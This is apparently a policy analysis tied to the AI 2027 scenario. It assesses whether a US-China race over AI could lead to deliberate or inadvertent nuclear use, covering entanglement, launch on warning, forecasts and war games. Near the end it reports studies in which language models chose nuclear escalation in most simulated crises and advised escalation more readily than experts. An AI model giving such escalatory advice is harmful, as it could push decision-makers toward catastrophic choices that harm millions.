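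The threat might still fail. Nuclear threats can more easily stop a rival from doing something new than make it give up something it is already doing. An AI project also advances in small daily steps, none of which is worth a nuclear war. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* describes a leading country that similarly extracts one concession at a time, although it could misjudge which demand would lead its rival to use nuclear weapons.

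Limited use means a small number of weapons, perhaps a low-yield warhead on an American base or ship, or an explosion over empty ocean. The Pentagon says China is probably developing warheads below 10 kilotons, which would suit the DF-26 missile. But destroying a base on Guam wouldn't slow OpenBrain, and attacking the data centers would take dozens of nuclear explosions in the United States, which no President would treat as limited. So limited use makes sense only as a more violent threat, meant to frighten Washington into a pause. It would be more plausible in a war over Taiwan that China was already losing.

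An all-out attack could end the American AI project but could not disarm the United States, because China has too few warheads to destroy every American missile silo and can't reliably find the submarines. American retaliation would very probably end Communist Party rule and destroy much of China. *L* therefore drops out of the comparison, so a leader trying to save his regime would gain nothing by attacking. An all-out attack would appeal only to a leader who preferred mutual destruction to American rule, and he would need other people to carry out his orders.

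If Chinese leaders came to believe what the General Secretary believes in November 2027, they would more likely than not make some kind of nuclear threat. Deliberate first use over AI alone would still be unlikely, with perhaps a few percent chance over the following eight months. Limited nuclear use would account for nearly all of that chance. These are rough guesses. They depend most on how sure Beijing is that losing the race means losing power, and on how confident it is that its missiles would survive a few more years, neither of which outsiders can observe well.

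## Could a war over AI become nuclear without either side intending it?

In the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, the President races ahead in the hope that any war with China would end in a deal before it went nuclear. That assumes both governments will recognize when they are close to nuclear war. But a war can become nuclear inadvertently, when one side does something it considers ordinary fighting and the other mistakes it for the start of a nuclear attack.

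### How a conventional attack can look like a nuclear one

The usual cause is entanglement, which means that conventional and nuclear forces share sites, sensors or communications. The physicist James Acton (2018), in *Escalation Through Entanglement*, worked out the problem for command and warning systems. The political scientist Caitlin Talmadge (2017), in *Would China Go Nuclear?*, did the same for China's nuclear forces. For a war between the United States and China, their arguments combine roughly like this:

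1. The United States attacks something for an ordinary military reason, such as a radar that helps China shoot at American aircraft.
2. China's nuclear forces depend on the same radar, so they are now partly blind.
3. Chinese leaders can't tell whether this was a side effect. An American plan to destroy their missiles would also begin by blinding them.
4. They prepare for the worst by taking warheads out of storage and sending mobile launchers into the field.
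5. American satellites see the preparations, and Washington wonders whether China is about to fire first.
6. One side uses a nuclear weapon, either to avoid losing its weapons or to frighten the other into stopping.

Leaders might also think nuclear war is coming anyway and want to destroy as many enemy missiles as they can while their own sensors still work. Acton calls this a damage-limitation window. It applies more to the United States, which has the larger arsenal.

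The best historical evidence comes from the Sino-Soviet border war of 1969, which Talmadge (2021) described to a congressional commission in *The U.S.-China Nuclear Relationship*. China started the fighting with an ambush and at first dismissed Moscow's nuclear threats. Then its leaders learned that Soviet officials had discussed attack plans with other governments. Three times they were convinced that a nuclear attack was imminent, and once they suspected that the plane bringing Soviet negotiators to Beijing was carrying nuclear weapons. China put its primitive missiles on alert, which created a serious risk of accidental launch. Archives later showed that Moscow had never meant to carry out its threat. The crisis ended in talks, as the President expects his to, but only after Chinese leaders had repeatedly prepared for an attack.

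### Launch on warning

The danger of a blinded radar depends on when China plans to retaliate. For decades China expected to absorb a nuclear attack and retaliate later, so a false alarm or a broken radar mattered little. Under launch on warning, a country fires its missiles when its sensors report an attack, before the enemy's warheads land. This protects the missiles, but leaders have only minutes to decide and depend completely on the sensors.

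The Carnegie Endowment (2024) noted China's growing interest in an early warning counterstrike posture, in which it would retaliate before an incoming first strike landed. In December 2025, the Pentagon concluded that China has several large warning radars and infrared satellites that would let it do this against an American strike (Richter and Tom, *Experts Indicate Evolving Safeguards for Early Warning Counterstrike Posture*, 2026). According to the Pentagon, the satellites can reportedly detect a missile within 90 seconds of launch and get a warning to a command center within three or four minutes.

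On an ordinary day, China probably can't launch most of its nuclear missiles on warning of an attack, because it stores most of its warheads separately from the missiles. In *For Better or for Worse*, Acton (2019) thought China would more likely adopt a launch-on-warning posture temporarily during a crisis. If so, its forces would be most sensitive to a false alarm when American attacks were most likely to damage its sensors.

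The US military requires two different kinds of sensor to confirm an attack before it retaliates. In 1983, Soviet satellites reported American missiles that didn't exist, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged the report to be wrong. Richter and Tom think China probably lacks a firm two-sensor rule. Chinese researchers are trying to combine radar and satellite data into a single assessment, partly with AI. Combining the data is faster, but it can hide that only one sensor detected anything. Richter and Tom rely mostly on published Chinese research, and they acknowledge that outsiders can't be confident about China's actual rules.

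### Three moves in the scenario

Cyber sabotage of the CDZ doesn't directly affect nuclear weapons, but it could spread to systems that China's missile forces also use. Stuxnet spread far beyond Iran's centrifuges, to around 100,000 computers. A Chinese engineer who finds American code in a command network also can't easily tell whether it is there to copy messages or to block them.

The other risk is specific to AI. By June 2028 in the slowdown ending, China has integrated DeepCent's models into its military. If officers used them to judge whether a missile warning was real, the data centers running the models would be part of the nuclear warning system, and an attack meant to slow down research could look like an attempt to disable it. But cyberattacks are probably the safest of the three moves. By February 2028 China has lived with them for a year, they put no missiles in the air, and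 Beijing knows that Washington wants to slow DeepCent down.

A strike on the CDZ would be much more alarming. Aircraft or cruise missiles would have to cross a defended coast, and the planners would probably want to disable its radars first. Open-source analysts have located large warning radars in Shandong and Zhejiang, the provinces north and south of Tianwan's. Talmadge points out that destroying air defenses for a conventional purpose also opens a corridor to China's nuclear forces. Chinese commanders also might not know whether the incoming warheads were nuclear. Richter and Tom cite a Chinese expert who argued in 2022 that nobody can tell a conventional Tomahawk from a nuclear one after launch. The US Navy retired its nuclear Tomahawks more than a decade ago, which weakens that concern, but some American bombers carry both conventional and nuclear weapons.

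A raid on Tianwan could also lead to escalation if it caused a meltdown, even if the Americans had only meant to cut the power. The effects might be comparable to those of a nuclear strike, and the Pentagon thinks Beijing could set aside its no-first-use pledge in such a case. China would be somewhat reassured because its satellites would detect no ballistic missiles and its silo fields are more than a thousand kilometers from Tianwan. A single raid that ended within hours would also be easier to recognize as a limited attack. Deliberate conventional retaliation is more likely than a nuclear response, but it could start the wider war in which entanglement matters most.

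A war over Taiwan would put far more of China's nuclear arsenal at risk. The DF-26 missile can reportedly switch quickly between conventional and nuclear warheads, so a strike on its launchers to protect American ships would also destroy nuclear launchers. The older DF-21 has separate nuclear and conventional brigades, but they are attached to the same bases. China uses the same shore transmitters to reach its attack submarines and its nuclear-armed missile submarines. If the United States destroyed those transmitters, Beijing could no longer give orders to the missile submarines. Sinking the attack submarines would remove the missile submarines' escorts.

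Talmadge thinks China might tolerate any one of these losses. Together they could persuade Chinese leaders that the United States was trying to destroy their whole arsenal, perhaps as a prelude to overthrowing the government. In AI 2027 they would already believe that Washington wanted to overthrow them, and in February 2028 that belief would be correct. The United States might also escalate, because China would attack American satellites that serve both conventional and nuclear forces. In 2018 the United States threatened a possible nuclear response to conventional attacks on its nuclear command and warning systems.

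Geography and restraint in choosing targets would both limit escalation. Several brigades of Chinese intercontinental missiles are in the far west, a long way from Taiwan, and Beijing may already regard its submarines as too vulnerable to count on. The United States could also avoid some targets on the mainland, though this would put it at a military disadvantage. A President fighting to win an AI race that might end within months would find that restraint harder to accept.

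### How likely is it?

Several experts think the theory overstates the danger. Kroenig and Massa (2021), in *Are Dual-Capable Weapon Systems Destabilizing?*, call the choice between using nuclear weapons and losing them a false dilemma, because a leader whose missiles are under threat nearly always has other options, and starting a nuclear war with a much stronger power is one of the worst choices available. They also find no case in the Cold War, the 1991 Gulf War or the rivalry between India and Pakistan in which entanglement led a leader to choose nuclear use.

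A more recent case supports them. In May 2025 India attacked the Nur Khan air base, close to the headquarters that manages Pakistan's nuclear weapons, and the two countries agreed to a ceasefire the same day. But that conflict lasted four days. No nuclear power has attacked another's radars, submarines and missile bases for weeks, which is the situation Talmadge describes, so the lack of nuclear use in past conflicts isn't very informative about it.

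Wu Riqiang, a Chinese specialist, also reached a reassuring conclusion in *Assessing China-U.S. Inadvertent Nuclear Escalation* (2022). He examined use-it-or-lose-it pressure, unauthorized or accidental launch, and damage limitation, and judged the overall risk "extremely low". In an earlier seminar at the Belfer Center, he had been more worried about China's vulnerable forces and the fog of war. His later conclusion depends on both sides taking precautions and restraining themselves. As far as the text of AI 2027 shows, neither government has prepared precautions for this kind of war.

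Talmadge (2018) quoted one expert who put the odds of a nuclear exchange "somewhere between nil and zero." He replied in Arcanum's *Would China Go Nuclear?* (2018) that she wrongly assumed an immediate, full-scale American assault on Chinese military targets. They disagree largely about how the United States would fight. Talmadge considers the risk very low in absolute terms, but growing.

Chinese strategists also seem to think nuclear escalation is unlikely. According to The World (2019), researchers who spoke to 24 of them found that they thought any nuclear use would quickly become an all-out exchange that neither side wants. If Chinese leaders share this view, they have a strong reason not to use nuclear weapons first, but they may also take more risks in a conventional war because they don't expect it to escalate.

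*U.S.-China Nuclear Escalation Risk* (Hu, Kamel and Story, 2026) reports that expert forecasters put the chance of a nuclear exchange between the two countries by 2030 at 1.3 percent. Their estimate rises to 3.4 percent if the United States deploys nuclear weapons in the region and falls to 1.1 percent if it doesn't, which implies that they thought a deployment about 9 percent likely.

The 1.3 percent risk of a nuclear exchange is an average over futures that mostly contain no war. If the chance of a war between the two countries by 2030 is 15 percent, which is only a guess, and a nuclear exchange happens only in such a war, then the risk once a war has started is close to 9 percent, including deliberate use. On these assumptions, the President is right that a deal would "probably" come in time.

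This doesn't mean the President should race. With an even chance of war, as assumed earlier, the total nuclear risk is a little over 4 percent. That is about twice what he should accept if China would have taken a good compromise in February, and less than half of what he could accept if no deal was possible. His war would probably be more likely to become nuclear than the forecasters estimated, because they were considering an ordinary war, not one in which China expects to lose its independence and each month brings years of progress in AI.

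### What war games add

In a 2022 war game set in 2027 and run by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, the team playing China detonated a nuclear weapon off Hawaii as a warning. The Center for Strategic and International Studies later added nuclear weapons to its Taiwan game and ran it 15 times with a war-gaming group at MIT. *Confronting Armageddon*, the report on those games (republished by the Republic of Agora, 2024), describes five that ended with a ceasefire and a Chinese withdrawal from Taiwan, one that returned to the status quo, and others that ended much worse, including in what it calls conflagration. The pressure to use nuclear weapons was greatest when the invasion was failing badly enough to threaten Communist Party rule.

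The report explicitly did not address how likely nuclear use is, so its 15 games can't show how often a war would go nuclear. Its players turned to nuclear weapons mainly because they were losing, not because they had misread an attack. Games are unlikely to produce that kind of mistake because players usually know the rules and can see much of the board.

Jacquelyn Schneider, who runs war games at the Hoover Institution, and two colleagues tested the cyber version of the mechanism by having 580 players handle a crisis between fictional nuclear powers. Some teams learned that their own nuclear command system had a cyber vulnerability, and some learned that they could attack the enemy's. Fear about their own vulnerability gave teams no immediate reason to fire first. The greater danger came from teams that trusted their cyber weapon too much and launched more aggressive attacks on the enemy's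 nuclear forces. This suggests that in AI 2027, a panicking General Secretary is less of a danger than a President who believes that AI can disable China's missiles.

Schneider and other colleagues also gave a fictional US-China crisis to 214 national security experts and to OpenAI language models. The models' responses broadly matched the experts' but could be more aggressive, and telling a model to play a pacifist or a sociopath made no significant difference. Schneider said in 2025 that the models seemed to understand escalation but not de-escalation. Most of the models in her tests are now several generations old.

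Newer models have not appeared less prone to escalation. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) cites a King's College London study in which models used nuclear weapons in 95 percent of simulated crises, or 20 of 21 games. Kenneth Payne ran the study, in which GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played against each other. Most of the nuclear use was on the battlefield rather than against cities. No model surrendered, and in most games an accident made at least one move more escalatory than the model had chosen.

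The results of these simulations depend on their design. In RUSI's *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, Leo Keay criticizes the King's study as too abstract to show much about real escalation. He supplied an AI model with military doctrine, historical cases and war-game findings, had it weigh escalation against restraint, and ran scenarios hundreds of times, including a war over Taiwan in 2030. Nuclear first use usually came when a side was about to lose the regional war, not when its survival was at stake, and it usually stayed limited. Keay says his tabletop exercises led him to the same conclusion. But he had already given the model war-game findings, so the agreement is weaker support than it seems.

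In the scenario's spring of 2028, the President and the General Secretary both take strategic advice from AIs. If those AIs resembled the ones Payne tested, each leader would hear mostly reasons to escalate, though such tests don't measure how a government would behave.

### Who decides, and who can call whom

Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in November 2024 that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Their statement is not legally binding and has no way to verify compliance, and Biden has left office. In June 2026, AI Frontiers still counted it among the barriers to automated launch. A US defense law for 2025 also calls for a human in the loop. The new US-China AI dialogue would be an obvious place to reaffirm the statement.

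Neither government wants to break the promise, so it is easy to keep. Xi alone can order a Chinese launch, and he has little reason to give AI that power. AI Frontiers cites a study of more than 9,000 AI procurement requests from the Chinese military, none of which concerned nuclear decisions. Richter and Tom also think automated retaliation is unlikely.

Human control helps less with inadvertent escalation, because a human is the one who makes the mistake. Leaders have traditionally had 15 to 30 minutes to check a warning and respond, and AI Frontiers says hypersonic weapons could cut that to less than ten. A leader with so little time will rely on sensor data, or on an AI's interpretation of it. The 2024 statement doesn't restrict AI in warning systems.

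Some remedies require few resources. Acton, Li and Zhao (2018) recommend first making officials and officers aware of the problem, so that a general who loses a radar considers an innocent explanation. Acton also suggests a norm against cyber interference with command and warning systems. Compliance would be hard to verify, and an American campaign that used hundreds of thousands of AI agents against China would badly strain the norm.

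Talmadge puts more weight on direct lines between leaders and especially between senior officers. These lines have often failed when they were needed. In March 1969 the Soviet premier tried to telephone Mao, and the Chinese operator refused to connect him. In February 2023 China's defense minister declined a call from his American counterpart after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon. Pete Hegseth, the US defense secretary, said in November 2025 that the United States and China had agreed to set up military channels to defuse incidents. A government could also use the separate channel for AI incidents, agreed in 2026, to explain a runaway cyberattack.

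During a strike on Tianwan, an American officer would need to tell Beijing within minutes that the missiles were conventional and that no more were coming. Beijing would have little reason to believe him, since a government planning a disarming attack would say the same thing.
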